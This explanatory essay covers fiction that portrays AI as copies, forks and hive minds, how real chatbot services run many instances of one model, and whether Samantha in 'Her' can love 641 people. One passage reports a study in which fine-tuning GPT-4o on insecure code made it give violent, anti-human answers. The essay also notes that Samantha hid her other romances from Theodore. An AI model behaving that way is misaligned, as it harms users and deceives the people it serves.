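# Fiction that depicts AI as copies, forks and hive minds

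## What does it mean for a fictional AI to be many, and how unusual is it?

Artificial intelligence has been a common subject of science fiction for about a century. Most of these stories give the AI one name, one voice and one continuous stream of thought. HAL 9000, the shipboard computer of *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), speaks to the astronauts in a calm voice and decides alone to kill them. Skynet, the military network of *The Terminator* (1984), commands armies of machines but is a single mind that decides to turn on humanity.

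This habit, the one-mind convention, probably comes from thinking of AIs as people. *A Political History of the Future*, a 2024 essay on the blog Lawyers, Guns & Money that runs from *Frankenstein* to recent television, observes that most of the stories it covers take it for granted that an AI is a person. Each human body holds one person, so an author who imagines a computer as a person usually also assumes, without noticing, that it is only one.

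Nothing about software requires an AI to be a single individual. A program can be copied exactly, and companies that offer chatbots run many instances of a model at once, each working on one conversation or task. A smaller body of fiction explores these possibilities, and some of it was written decades before such systems existed.

### Four ways of being many

The least drastic way to make an AI plural is to have a single AI hold many conversations at once. In the film *Her*, a lonely man falls in love with Samantha, an AI, and then learns that she is talking with thousands of other people at the same time.

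Other stories duplicate a mind, so the original and the copy both exist and somebody can put the copy to work. Examples include the cookie in *Black Mirror*, a digital copy of a living person's mind, and the upload in *Pantheon*, a human mind copied into software.

Forking begins in much the same way, by splitting one running mind into two or more that share a past, but these minds then go separate ways. Merging combines separate copies, or what they have learned, into one. In Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora*, the software people send copies of themselves to many stars. The narrator of Ann Leckie's *Ancillary Justice* is a warship's AI with thousands of human bodies, one of which ends up on its own.

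A hive mind consists of many bodies or programs that share thoughts continuously and act as one, as the Borg do in *Star Trek* and the geth, a race of networked machines, do in *Mass Effect*. The term comes from insects. Matthews (2023), in *Hive and Distributed Mind*, quotes the biologists Bert Hölldobler and Edward O. Wilson as saying that no worker ant carries a plan of the colony in its brain. By contrast, the Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Hive Minds* notes that in Orson Scott Card's *Ender's Game* books the alien queens do all the thinking and the workers only carry out their will.

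| Kind of plurality | Work | Date and medium |
|---|---|---|
| One AI in many conversations | *Her* | 2013, film |
| Duplicated minds | *Black Mirror* (the cookie episodes) | from 2014, television |
| Duplicated minds | *Pantheon* | from 2022, animated television |
| Forks that diverge or merge | *Diaspora* | 1997, novel |
| Forks that diverge or merge | *Ancillary Justice* | 2013, novel |
| Hive minds | The Borg in *Star Trek* | from 1989, television and film |
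| Hive minds | The geth in *Mass Effect* | from 2007, video games |

The categories of copy, fork and hive mind overlap. Gizmodo Australia, in a list of ten stories about plural minds, treats *Ancillary Justice* as a hive mind and finds its central idea very close to that of *Her*. The table lists it as a fork because of what happens once the parts of the ship's mind stop agreeing or lose contact. Every copy also becomes a fork as soon as it has an experience that the original lacks, so the difference between the two categories is one of emphasis. *Black Mirror* focuses on what people do to a copy, while *Diaspora* focuses on what becomes of one.

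### Four questions to put to every work

A single work can fit two of these kinds, so it helps to ask of any work whether its copies share an origin, memories or goals, and whether they communicate while they are running.

Similar questions arise in law. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on who should be liable for what AI agents do, discusses whether a hypothetical agent that starts seventeen instances of itself to work on a computer network is one agent or seventeen. Counting by model gives one, because all seventeen have the same origin, while counting by instance gives seventeen. The paper's third option is to count by shared goals, so the answer depends on whether the instances still share goals, which could change during the job.

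As the same paper points out, copies with the same origin need not share memories. Someone copying an AI can copy only the weights (the trained numbers that make up the model), the weights and the standing instructions, or both of those and the entire conversation so far. A copy of the weights alone has the same origin as the other copies but remembers nothing they have done. In fiction, copies nearly always wake up with a full set of memories, and much of the drama comes from their belief that they are the original.

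The clearest difference between Samantha and the chatbots that people compare with her is that her copies communicate while running. *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* (2025), an essay on what sort of self a chatbot could have, points out that Samantha knows how many conversations she is holding and how many users she loves. Instances of a present-day chatbot that serve different users share little beyond their origin and have no access to one another's experiences.

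Leckie, in *Here's how artificial intelligence might really see the world*, goes further and suggests that communication may be what makes a mind one or several. Her evidence comes from split-brain patients, whose surgeons have cut the main connection between the two halves of the brain as a last resort against severe epilepsy. An experimenter can show a picture of a teacup to the right half only and ask that half to choose a related object. The left hand, which the right half controls, picks up a teaspoon. Asked why, the patient answers with the left half, which handles speech in most people and never saw the teacup. The patient either does not know or makes up a reason, such as wanting a closer look at the pattern on the handle, and believes it. Leckie reasons that if cutting a link can make one brain behave a little like two people, a good enough link between many brains might make them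 one. She rightly calls this a big "if", since the two halves of a patient's brain still share a body, a past and some minor connections. Her suggestion is still a reason to treat the third question separately.

Members of a group can share a goal without sharing a mind, as soldiers in an army do, and perfect copies of one mind may still fall out. *Ancillary Justice* is partly about an entity whose own identities disagree. Knowing that copies are "the same" is therefore not enough to predict what they will do as a group.

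### Cyborgs, uploads and older group minds

Several of the works in the table are not about AI in a strict sense. Sci-fi Interfaces' *Gendered AI initial results* (2019), a survey of AI characters on screen, includes a character only if its intelligence is in non-biological circuitry. The fully robotic wives in the 1975 film *The Stepford Wives* qualify, but those in the 2004 remake do not, because they have human brains in robotic bodies. This rule also excludes the Borg, who are cyborgs, living people whom the collective has captured, fitted with machinery and joined to its network. Uploads and cookies qualify, but they begin as people, and the survey has a separate tag for AIs that are copies of humans.

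Stories about uploads and the Borg still bear on AI because the four questions do not depend on what a mind is made of or where it came from. The owner of an uploaded person can duplicate the file, run a hundred copies at once or delete one, and engineers can do the same with a trained model. The Borg show what continuous communication might do to the members of a group, whatever they were before. The comparison is limited, though, because an upload remembers a childhood and expects, as people do, to be the only one of itself. Much of the horror in *Black Mirror* depends on that expectation, which an AI with no such past would not necessarily share.

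The Borg also belong to a tradition older than the electronic computer. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction traces the alien hive society to H. G. Wells's *The First Men in the Moon* (1901), the first of many that writers modelled on ants and other social insects. David H. Keller brought the hive to human society in *The Human Termites* (1929), and most later novels of that sort present the idea as repugnant, an extreme form of the totalitarian state. Olaf Stapledon instead presented the group mind as harmonious, and perhaps the destiny of the species, in *Last and First Men* (1930) and *Star Maker* (1937). In Robert A. Heinlein's *Methuselah's Children* (1941), humans meet an alien society that could absorb them, a threat the Borg later made famous. Theodore Sturgeon's *More than Human* and Arthur C. Clarke's *Childhood's End*, both from 1953, again treated the group mind as an evolutionary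 step. Telepathy usually linked the minds in such stories. Writers who imagined networked machines could therefore draw on both fearful and hopeful stories about many different minds becoming one. They had much less of a tradition to draw on for one mind becoming many, which is the case that copying software raises.

### How common is plural AI in fiction?

Nobody seems to have counted how often fictional AIs are plural. The newsletter Stat Significant estimates that AI of some kind appears in nearly 15% of mainstream films this decade, but it does not separate single AIs from plural ones. The available evidence, most of it indirect, suggests that plural AIs are a minority.

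The nearest thing to a count comes from Osawa, Miyamoto and colleagues (2022), in *Visions of Artificial Intelligence and Robots in Science Fiction*. Working with Japanese critics and a novelist, they collected 115 fictional AIs, 93 of them from novels, and had two experts score each one on a five-step scale from 0 to 1 for a series of traits. One trait, "crowd", measures how far a number of AIs act together as a group. The researchers then sorted the AIs into four clusters by computer:

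| Cluster | Number of AIs | Mean "crowd" score |
|---|---|---|
| Human-like characters | 46 | 0.01 |
| Buddies, such as vehicles (includes HAL) | 26 | 0.11 |
| Infrastructure (includes Skynet) | 25 | 0.16 |
| Simple machines | 18 | 0.28 |

The average score, weighted by cluster size, is about 0.11. For the simple machines, the published figures are consistent with about five AIs having the full score and thirteen having zero. For the 46 human-like characters, they are consistent with one AI having half the full score and the rest having zero. The simple machines also score very low on consciousness and language. On this evidence, fiction tends to depict AIs as many when they barely have minds, as with swarms or batches of devices, and to depict human-like AIs as single individuals.

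Osawa and colleagues also found that fictional AIs with higher crowd scores tended to score lower on an axis they call "humanity". They suggest that people find it hard to imagine an intelligence made of many simpler ones. They may be right, but they analysed the traits of fictional AIs and did not test any readers.

The crowd score has obvious gaps as a measure of plural AI. It measures acting together, so it would probably miss Samantha, whose conversations are separate, and a cookie that works alone in somebody's kitchen. The sample is mostly Japanese and American. The experts chose it for variety, which should have favoured odd designs over ordinary ones, and if it did, the true share of group AIs in fiction is even lower. But they took only the most distinctive AI from each work, so they could have missed groups of AIs in the background.

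Other surveys help less because their design assumes the one-mind convention. Sci-fi Interfaces lists 327 AI characters from films and television between 1927 and 2018, one to a row. It records traits such as each character's body, apparent gender, goodness and subservience, but not how many minds the character has. *The Fictional Archetypes of AI* (Peiro, Loup and Aroles, 2025) records eleven facts about each of 113 films, from the director to the box office, but not whether the AI is one or many. Its software analysis of the plot synopses separates films that treat AI as an individual from films that treat it as a system, and about half of the text the software could classify falls on the individual side. But a system can be a single machine, like the military computer in *WarGames* (1983), which falls on the system side.

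The largest collection, *SciFi-Benchmark* (Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani, 2025), has the same bias in the grammar of its questions. It used a language model to recall 824 works, some of them non-fiction, and to turn moments when a robot or AI makes a decision into test questions. The questions about Skynet and HAL each begin with "I am" and end with "What do I do?" A hive or a set of quarrelling copies would not fit easily into that form.

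Critics' lists and essays agree with the crowd scores. Gizmodo Australia compiled its ten stories because *Her* and the television series *Person of Interest* seemed to herald a wave of AIs with plural selves. Yet only one of the ten, *Ancillary Justice*, centres on an AI in the usual sense. The others concern telepaths, aliens, drugged partygoers and the like, and the closest to AI are a nanotechnological city and some sentient nanomachines. Walton (2024), in *Machine Learning in Contemporary Science Fiction*, looked mainly at short fiction from the preceding decade and found that it still dealt with the twentieth-century questions of whether a machine can feel, whether it can love and whether it will rebel. The number of selves a machine has is not one of these questions. Walton does single out A. E. Currie's *Death Ray* (2022), in which three different AIs are all modelled on the same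 dead man, and thinks that having three of them unsettles the reader's urge to treat any one as human.

There may soon be a proper count of these stories. Theme Ontology, a public database, tags 4,336 stories with 2,990 defined themes and gives a written reason for each tag, so somebody could search it for copies, forks and hives. They would first have to decide what qualifies as many. If a shared origin and goal were enough, Skynet, the most familiar single AI in cinema, would qualify because its machines share both.

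## How does a real AI system run as many copies?

Writers of fiction rarely explain how their plural AIs work, which is partly why it is hard to decide whether to count them as one or many. Engineers have published detailed descriptions of real systems. When thousands of people use a chatbot at the same time, they generally use the same weights, which the company has loaded onto many machines. Each conversation has its own context and running state. A single chip can work on dozens of conversations at once, and the company can move a conversation between machines without the user noticing.

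Llama 3 70B, which Meta released in 2024, is a convenient example because Meta published its dimensions. It is much weaker than current models, but they run in broadly the same way.

### One file on many machines

The weights of Llama 3 70B are a file of about 70 billion numbers. At two bytes per number, the file takes up about 140 gigabytes (GB). The graphics processors (GPUs) that Meta describes in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) have 80 GB of memory each, so an operator has to split the file over two or more of these chips, which exchange intermediate results as they run the model. A "copy" of a large model in a data centre therefore usually runs on a group of chips. To serve more people, the operator loads the same file onto more groups.

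The weights stay fixed while the model is running, whatever users type, so a model does not learn from its conversations as a person would. They change only when the developer trains the model further and replaces the file. *Efficient Memory Management for Large Language Model Serving with PagedAttention* (Kwon, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced vLLM, a program for running language models, and its design is still in use. In the paper's example, a model with 13 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights) runs on one 40 GB chip. The weights fill about 65% of the chip's memory. Close to 30% holds the state of the conversations in progress, and the program creates and deletes this state as requests come and go.

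A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In a sample of English, Llama 3's tokens average 3.94 characters. To write an answer, the system runs the text so far through the model's weights and gets a probability for each token in its vocabulary, which has 128,000 tokens in Llama 3. It picks one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process until it picks a token that marks the end. An instance is this process running on one conversation. The process usually isn't running while the user reads the answer or is away.

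### The key-value cache

Each new token depends on all the earlier ones. Redoing the earlier calculations at every step would be very slow, so the system stores the intermediate results it will need again. Engineers call this store the key-value cache, and it is the running state of an instance.

*Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) describes what the cache contains. As a token passes through the model, each layer calculates two lists of numbers for it, a "key" and a "value". The key labels the kind of information available at that point in the text, and the value holds the information. When the model processes a later token, it calculates a "query", compares it with all the stored keys and retrieves the values whose keys match best. In the paper's example, the model continues the phrase "Michael Jordan plays". At "Jordan", it retrieves information about "Michael", combines the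 two and recalls from its weights that this person plays basketball. At "plays", it retrieves that result and predicts "basketball".

The cache can also hold something like a plan. Beckmann and Butlin describe an experiment in which Lindsey and colleagues (2025) asked Anthropic's model Claude for a line to rhyme with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Claude's line ended in "a starving rabbit". The researchers found that a pattern representing "rabbit" was active inside the model before it wrote the first word of the line. The cache carries this pattern forward, and the pattern steers each word towards the rhyme.

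The size of the cache follows from the model's dimensions. Llama 3 70B has 80 layers, and each layer calculates keys and values in 8 parallel sets, called heads. A key or a value in one head is a list of 128 numbers. Meta's paper implies this figure, since it divides a width of 8,192 among 64 heads for the queries, and *Parallelization Strategies for Dense LLM Deployment* (2026) states it outright for the 3.1 version. At two bytes per number, the cache for one token takes up:

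80 layers × 8 heads × 128 numbers × 2 (key and value) × 2 bytes = 327,680 bytes

This is about 0.33 megabytes (MB) per token. The table compares the text of a conversation with the state the model builds from it, up to Llama 3.1's limit of 128,000 tokens.

| Length of conversation | Text alone | Key-value cache | Cache as a share of the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tokens | 4 kilobytes | 0.33 GB | 0.2% |
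| 10,000 tokens | 39 kilobytes | 3.3 GB | 2.3% |
| 128,000 tokens | 504 kilobytes | 42 GB | 30% |

A conversation of 10,000 tokens, or roughly 7,000 words of English, therefore has a state more than 80,000 times as large as its text. That state is still only about a fortieth the size of the weights, so most of the data an instance needs to run is identical across instances.

These proportions depend heavily on the model's design. Kwon and colleagues use Meta's older 13-billion-parameter OPT model as an example, which needs about 0.8 MB per token. That is more than twice as much as Llama 3 70B needs, though OPT has less than a fifth of the parameters. Llama 3 saves memory by sharing 8 sets of keys and values among its 64 query heads. With 64 separate sets, the 10,000-token conversation would need 26 GB.

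Newer models need a much smaller cache. The Chinese company DeepSeek reports in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) that the larger model of that series needs a tenth of the cache of its predecessor, V3.2, in a context of a million tokens. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a model with 552 billion parameters whose main cache takes up 890 bytes per token, about 370 times less than Llama's. The model also keeps a smaller store for the most recent text, which stops growing after a certain length. The main cache for a conversation of 10,000 tokens is about 9 MB, the size of a few photographs. Even at half a byte per parameter, the weights would take up 276 GB, about 31,000 times as much. The Llama figures are therefore a cautious basis for any claim that an additional instance needs little memory.

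### Many conversations on one chip

To produce one token, a chip has to load the model's weights from memory into its processing units. Loading them for a single conversation wastes most of the chip's computing capacity, because moving the weights takes longer than calculating with them. Operators therefore process many conversations in a batch, so each pass through the weights produces the next token for all of them. Early systems made new requests wait until the whole batch had finished. Kwon and colleagues explain that in current systems, an answer leaves the batch as soon as it is complete, and a new request can join at the next step.

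Memory then sets the limit. A server with eight 80 GB chips has 640 GB. Loading Llama 3 70B leaves about 500 GB, enough for about 150 conversations of 10,000 tokens each if nothing else takes up space. Older programs would have handled far fewer because they reserved room for the longest answer each request might need. When Kwon and colleagues measured such systems, only 20% to 38% of the memory set aside for caches held useful data. Their program divides each cache into small blocks and puts them wherever there is room, much as an operating system does with a computer's memory. It handled two to four times as many requests at the same response speed.

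Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism* reproduces DeepSeek's statistics for 24 hours in February 2025, which show a similar pattern in a working service. DeepSeek used an average of about 227 servers, each with eight chips, and produced 168 billion tokens of output, or 1.9 million per second. Each answer was generated at 20 to 22 tokens per second, which implies that about 90,000 answers were in progress at once on average, or about 50 per chip. A model of that size runs across many chips at once, so each chip did not simply handle 50 answers of its own, but the figures do rule out one machine per user.

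A chip can process two strangers' conversations in the same hundredth of a second without mixing their content. The program keeps a list of the memory blocks that belong to each conversation, and the model retrieves keys and values only from those blocks. The conversations can have a trivial effect on each other's arithmetic, because a chip may add numbers in a different order depending on the size of the batch, and rounding then changes the last digits. *DeepSeek-V4* describes software that removes this effect, so that the same input gives exactly the same numbers whatever else is in the batch.

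### Moving a conversation between machines

A company can send each new message in a conversation to whichever server is free. In an example that Beckmann and Butlin take from the philosopher David Chalmers, servers in New York, Texas and California handle three successive steps of one conversation. *How to Count AIs* cites this kind of movement between servers as one reason the law cannot identify an AI by a physical object, the way it identifies a human by their body.

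The new server needs the key-value cache. It can receive the cache itself, which is 3.3 GB in the Llama example, or receive the 39 kilobytes of text and recalculate the cache. Recalculating is quicker than it sounds because the tokens are already known, so the model can process them in parallel instead of one at a time.

Beckmann and Butlin call recalculation the standard practice, but it may be becoming less common as caches shrink. In DeepSeek's figures for February 2025, the system found 56% of its input tokens in caches already saved to disk, although some of these were probably standard instructions shared by many conversations. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* also keeps caches on disk or in a server's ordinary memory for later use. Even a single answer can involve two machines. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) describes a setup in which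 some servers only process prompts and others only write answers, so the first server has to send the cache to the second before the first word of most answers appears on the screen.

Recalculation restores the same state, apart from small rounding differences. If the move happened in the middle of Claude's rhyme, the new server would also rebuild the pattern for "rabbit", and the line would very probably end as planned.

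The result is different if the service switches to another model during a conversation, as some do when they pass a hard question to a model that reasons for longer. A model can't use another model's keys and values, so the new model has to process the text from the beginning and build its own cache. Beckmann and Butlin imagine a switch after the words "His hunger". The new model has those two words but not the first model's plan, and it might continue with "grew into a lifelong habit". The user would still see one conversation under one name.

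Hardware can also make instances of the same model behave differently. Anthropic runs Claude on chips from Amazon, Nvidia and Google. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) describes infrastructure faults that degraded some answers in August and September 2025. In the worst hour, a routing error affected 16% of requests to the model Sonnet 4. A separate fault on the Google chips corrupted some of the output of three models for several days. Two people could therefore ask the same model the same question on the same afternoon, and one could get a good answer while the other got a garbled one, even though the weights were identical.

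### Forking a conversation

Since September 2025, ChatGPT users have been able to fork a conversation from any message through a menu option. Ars Technica's *ChatGPT's new branching feature is a good reminder* (2025) reports that the new conversation contains the whole history up to that message, while the original remains intact. Users had asked for this for years, and TechRadar's *ChatGPT has added a great new feature* presents it as a way to follow a tangent without losing track of the original discussion.

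Forking takes little time or memory because the system copies almost nothing. Both forks use the same weights, which are already loaded, and they can share the cache for their common past because neither will change it. Kwon and colleagues built this into their program as a command called "fork". After a fork, both conversations point to the same blocks of memory, and a counter on each block records that two conversations are using it. When one of them has to add a token to a partly full shared block, the program copies only that block, and the two continue separately. With the four-token blocks in the paper's illustration, Llama 3 70B would need to copy 1.3 MB of a 3.3 GB cache.

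Suppose somebody forks the 10,000-token conversation a hundred times, and each fork adds 500 tokens. The shared 10,000 tokens take up 3.3 GB and the hundred new endings take up 16.4 GB, or about 20 GB in total. Storing a separate full cache for each fork would take about 344 GB. Copying the weights for each fork as well, which is closer to how fiction duplicates a character's whole mind, would add 14,000 GB.

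Systems have long used forks that no user sees. A programming assistant may write several answers to one request so that the user can choose between them. Some translation systems keep a handful of promising half-finished sentences, extend each by a word, keep the best results and delete the rest. Kwon and colleagues found that letting these candidates share memory saved up to 55% of the cache. Companies can also calculate the cache for the standing instructions at the start of every conversation once and reuse it for everyone. Strangers' conversations may then share their first few pages of memory, though those pages hold nothing about either user.

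Two forks have identical states at the moment they separate. If the system always picked the most probable token and there were no rounding differences, they would produce identical text until somebody typed something different. But most chatbots pick tokens partly at random. If two forks have a 90% chance of picking the same token at each step, the chance that they still match after 50 tokens is 0.9 to the power of 50, or about 1 in 200. The first mismatch matters more than later ones because each fork calculates its next probabilities from its own text. If one fork happens to begin its answer with "Yes" and the other with "No", they will usually go on to argue opposite cases, even though they have the same weights and the same past.

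Forks diverge further when they receive different input. A user might branch a conversation about a job offer, then tell one fork to assume that they accept and the other to assume that they decline. Each fork then caches keys and values that depend on all the preceding text in that fork. A program cannot simply splice the two caches together, which is one reason merging is harder than forking.

### What instances share

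Two instances of one model have the same weights and therefore the same knowledge, abilities and trained habits, including a default character. Beckmann and Butlin discuss an experiment by Lu and colleagues (2026), who asked three open models, including a later version of Llama 3 70B, to play 275 roles and recorded the models' internal activity for each one. The roles differed most in how close they were to the helpful assistant that developers train models to be, with teachers and librarians at one end and ghosts and demons at the other. In two of the three models, "hive" and "swarm" were at the opposite end from "teenager" on the second-largest difference. A single instance can therefore play a collective, so whether a chatbot talks like one mind or many does not show how many instances are running.

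Because the character is in the weights, changing the weights affects every instance that uses them. Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's GPT-4o further on 6,000 examples of insecure computer code. The resulting model gave violent and anti-human answers to questions unrelated to programming, while a version trained on secure code did not. An operator who loaded the first model's weights onto a thousand servers would have the same problem on all of them. But if one user talks an instance into behaving badly, the effect normally stays in that conversation.

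Information from one conversation likewise reaches other instances only if someone builds a channel for it, as engineers do for teams of sub-agents. The table shows the usual case for a service that runs one model with its memory feature turned on.

| | Chats of two different users | Two chats of the same user | Two forks of one chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Shared | Shared | Shared |
| Notes saved about the user | Separate | Shared | Shared |
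| Earlier conversation | Separate | Available through notes or a search | Shared up to the fork |
| New messages as they arrive | Separate | Separate | Separate |

### Memory as saved text

The notes in the table come from memory features, a fairly recent addition that saves text from one conversation and puts it into the context of a later one. Without these notes, each new chat begins with the weights and the company's standing instructions, but no information about the user.

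OpenAI's *Dreaming*, a 2026 announcement, describes how ChatGPT's memory developed. In April 2024 the company introduced "saved memories", short notes that the system wrote during a chat, mostly when the user gave a strong hint such as "remember I'm traveling to Singapore in July". OpenAI compares the result to talking with someone who took a few notes and forgot everything else. The notes also went out of date. In April 2025 OpenAI added a background process, which it calls dreaming, that compiles notes from a user's past chats without being asked. The 2026 version also revises old notes, so that a planned trip to Singapore becomes a past trip once the date has passed. Users can read a summary of what the system has stored and correct it.

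Anthropic took a similar route. According to Axios' *Anthropic's Claude adds new memory features* (2025), the company gave memory to business customers in September 2025 and to individual subscribers the following month. At first the system wrote one summary of a user's chats and updated it every 24 hours. Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, a help page from 2026, describes a newer version that saves notes on separate topics during the chat. If a user mentions that a deadline has moved, the next conversation will start with the new date. Paying users can also ask Claude to search their old chats. The system then finds relevant passages and adds them to the current context. Notes from a project stay within that project, and an "incognito" chat leaves no notes.

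These features make a chatbot seem more like one continuous individual, but they carry over very little of an instance's state. A note of 100 tokens is about 400 characters long. The conversation that produced it may have had gigabytes of keys and values, including half-formed plans and associations that never appeared in the text, and the note preserves none of them. A new instance processes the note like any other text and builds fresh keys and values from it, much as a doctor taking over a patient works from the file.

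OpenAI warns users that deleting a chat does not necessarily delete a memory saved from it, and Anthropic's notes also remain after the chat is gone. An instance may therefore have a fact about a user in its context even though no record remains of the conversation in which the user mentioned it. Users can also edit a note, and the next instance cannot tell from the note alone that it was changed.

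The notes are plain text, so they do not depend on any particular model's weights. Anthropic offers an experimental feature that lets users import memories from another company's assistant or export their Claude memories for use elsewhere. A rival model can then use the user's name and mention their trip to Singapore, although no instance of it has ever spoken to them.

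## Could one AI hold thousands of conversations, as Samantha does in Her?

A large chatbot service holds far more than a few thousand conversations at once, but no single instance is aware of them all. In Spike Jonze's 2013 film *Her*, Samantha is aware of all her conversations, and her romance with a man never recovers after she tells him how many there are.

Theodore Twombly is a lonely man going through a divorce who writes personal letters for other people. He buys OS ONE, advertised as the first artificially intelligent operating system, which names itself Samantha, and they become a couple. Jonze's 2011 draft of the screenplay for *Her* differs from the film in places, but in it Theodore already learns how many others Samantha is talking to and how many she is in love with, which ends his idea of the relationship.

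### The scene on the subway steps

Theodore tries to call Samantha from the lunch room at work, but his device cannot find an operating system. He panics and runs out into the street. She calls him back as he is going down the steps of a subway station. She explains that she had shut down for an upgrade and had emailed him about it. She and a group of other OSes wrote the upgrade, which lets them run without matter.

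Theodore notices that Samantha says "we", and asks whether she talks to anyone else while they are talking. He then asks whether she is talking to any "other people or OS's or anything" now, and she says she is talking to 8,316 others. When he asks whether she is in love with anyone else, she says she is in love with 641. She tells him that it started in the last few weeks, that she can't stop it, and that it makes her love him more. He says that she is either his or not his, and she replies that she is both.

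The 8,316 need not all be human, because of how he phrased the question. By this point Samantha also talks to a lot of other software. On a trip to a cabin in the woods, she introduces Theodore to Alan Watts, a philosopher who died in the 1970s. A group of OSes in California have recreated him from his writings. Watts mentions that he and Samantha have been having a few dozen conversations at once. She then asks if Theodore would mind them communicating "post-verbally", after which he hears only tones and static.

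Soon after the scene on the steps, all the OSes leave together. Samantha says her life with Theodore is like a book she loves but now reads so slowly that the spaces between the words seem almost infinite, and that she lives in those spaces. She says it would be hard to explain where she is going. That night Theodore knocks on the door of his friend Amy, whose OS has also left.

### One Samantha or many?

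Samantha could be one subject who attends to everybody at once. Or there could be thousands of instances with the same name and voice, and Theodore has fallen in love with one of them.

Most of Samantha's lines fit the idea that she is a single subject. She tells friends that without a body she can be "anywhere and everywhere simultaneously". She readily says how many conversations she is having, and she describes all 641 loves as her own. In their last conversation, Theodore asks again whether she is talking to anyone else, and she answers, "No, just you." She seems able to turn all her attention to one person.

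Other lines suggest separate systems. The installation program asks Theodore a few questions, including one about his mother, and then starts his "individualized operating system". Amy uses an OS called Ellie that her husband left behind. A woman at Amy's office is dating somebody else's OS, and a man Amy knows keeps making advances to his own OS and being turned down. These lines show that Samantha and Ellie are different individuals, but not that Samantha herself is several. The reading that best fits the script is that the company sold many separate minds and at least one of them learned to hold thousands of conversations.

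The philosopher Troy Jollimore (2015), in *This Endless Space between the Words*, doubts that there is one continuing Samantha. The film reveals little about her hardware. If she runs on different machines at different times, he suggests, she is like a character played by a series of actors whom nobody can tell apart. This doubt would apply even if she spoke only to Theodore and not to 8,316 others.

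A single mind could also hold thousands of conversations by taking turns. When Theodore asks for her name, Samantha reads a book of 180,000 names in two hundredths of a second, or 9 million names per second. People speak at about 150 words per minute, so 8,317 conversations, including Theodore's, come to about 21,000 words per second, or about 0.2% of her reading speed. Choosing what to say is harder than reading a list, but she could plausibly attend to one person at a time and get through all the others before Theodore says his next word.

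The farewell is harder to explain if there is only one Samantha. If she gave Theodore and each of the 641 others ten minutes of undivided attention, the goodbyes would take more than four days, so either she started well before that evening or "just you" is a white lie.

### What Samantha could say if she were a 2026 assistant

*Her* was right that one AI product would talk to a huge number of people at once, though the number it imagined now looks small. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's* (2026) reports that Adam Fry, who leads OpenAI's consumer products, put ChatGPT at 1.2 billion active users in November 2026. ClawBeat's *OpenAI* (2026), a summary of an interview with Fry, gives this as a weekly figure and adds that 250 million people a week use ChatGPT by voice, including those who only dictate. If each of the 1.2 billion talks with ChatGPT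 for ten minutes a week, about 1.2 million people are talking to it at any moment, over 140 times as many as talk to Samantha.

The film portrays such a service inaccurately by having Samantha know about her other conversations. The table compares some of what she tells Theodore with what an ordinary chatbot could truthfully tell him.

| Subject | Samantha | An instance of a 2026 assistant |
|---|---|---|
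| Other conversations | She is in 8,316 of them | Other instances of the model are probably talking to people now, but it can't see how many or what about |
| Other loves | There are 641 | It has no record of any, though other instances may be telling other users that they love them |
| The hours when he is asleep | She will be lonely, if only for a minute | Nothing happens in this conversation between his last message and his next one |
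| How she is changing | Faster than before, which unsettles her | Its weights are the same as on the first day, but it may have more notes about him |
| The upgrade | She wrote it with other OSes | The company decides when to replace the model |
| Her attention at the farewell | Only on him | Only on him, as in every conversation |

A company could easily give each instance a live count of conversations. The instance could then read out "8,316" as quickly as Samantha does, but it still could not tell Theodore anything about the people in the other conversations. An assistant that starts sub-agents does learn about other instances, because they report back to it, but those instances are working on the same user's task.

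If Theodore asked a chatbot whether it loved anyone else, a truthful answer might upset him more than Samantha's did. Nobody has settled whether a chatbot can love anyone. But an instance could tell him that every other instance has the same trained habits, so if his late-night confessions led this one to say it loved him, similar confessions would probably lead the others to say the same to other users. Samantha fell in love with 641 of the thousands of people she talked to, whether or not she chose them, so Theodore can still believe that she loves him for something particular about him.

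### Can she love him and 641 others?

Jollimore thinks Theodore is right to be devastated. He has several doubts about Samantha, including whether she is conscious and whether a being without a body can have emotions, but he sets these aside for the sake of argument. He concludes that even if Samantha were conscious and had feelings, she could not love Theodore romantically, because romantic love needs a kind of focus that she is unable to give.

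He starts from Robert Nozick's account of love, in which two people form a "we" and each one's well-being depends on the other's. If something wonderful happens to Theodore, Samantha must weigh it against the good and bad days of 641 other partners, so her happiness cannot depend specially on his. Their knowledge of each other is just as lopsided, because she has read all his emails while he has seen only a tiny part of her life.

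In the film, Samantha answers this by saying that the heart is not a box that fills up. Jollimore takes her to mean that Theodore gets as much attention as a human partner would give him, and that the others get what is left over. The first of his two replies is that lovers care about their relative share of a partner's attention at least as much as the absolute amount. People happily accept partners of modest abilities, but they want a large part of whatever attention the partner has. If Samantha divides her attention equally among her conversations, Theodore gets about 0.012% of it.

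Jollimore's second reply concerns what attention is like from the inside. If a person had eyes all the way round their head, their whole visual experience would differ from ours, not just at the sides. In the same way, he argues, no part of Samantha's mind is just like the mind of a woman in love with Theodore. He thinks human love is what it is partly because one person dominates the lover's whole field of consciousness, and that a mind with Samantha's capacities could never have that experience.

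People who reject exclusivity in love will not accept Jollimore's starting point. In *But why Her?*, Ramirez, Clark and Gupta discuss his argument alongside non-monogamous accounts of romantic love, on which a person can love several partners. Parents can love several children, and one child's success does not make another's death hurt less. Jollimore mentions children as a possible exception to the priority a partner should have. But if a parent's feelings for one child need not be averaged with their feelings for the others, it isn't obvious why Samantha's feelings for Theodore must be averaged with her feelings for the other people she loves.

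The argument about relative share also looks weaker for Samantha than for a human. A wife whose busy husband gives her ten minutes a day has reason to mind, because he could give her more and she would benefit from it. Theodore can only follow one conversation at a time, so he would hear the same voice saying the same things if Samantha dropped the other 8,316. He might still want to come first, as many people do, but that doesn't show that what she feels isn't love.

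Ramirez and colleagues nevertheless leave open whether any theory of love can cover 641 simultaneous romances. Non-monogamy among humans involves far fewer people. It also normally depends on everyone involved knowing about it, and Samantha hid her other romances from Theodore for weeks. Whether or not she loves all 641, her apology for not telling him suggests she knows that hiding them was wrong.

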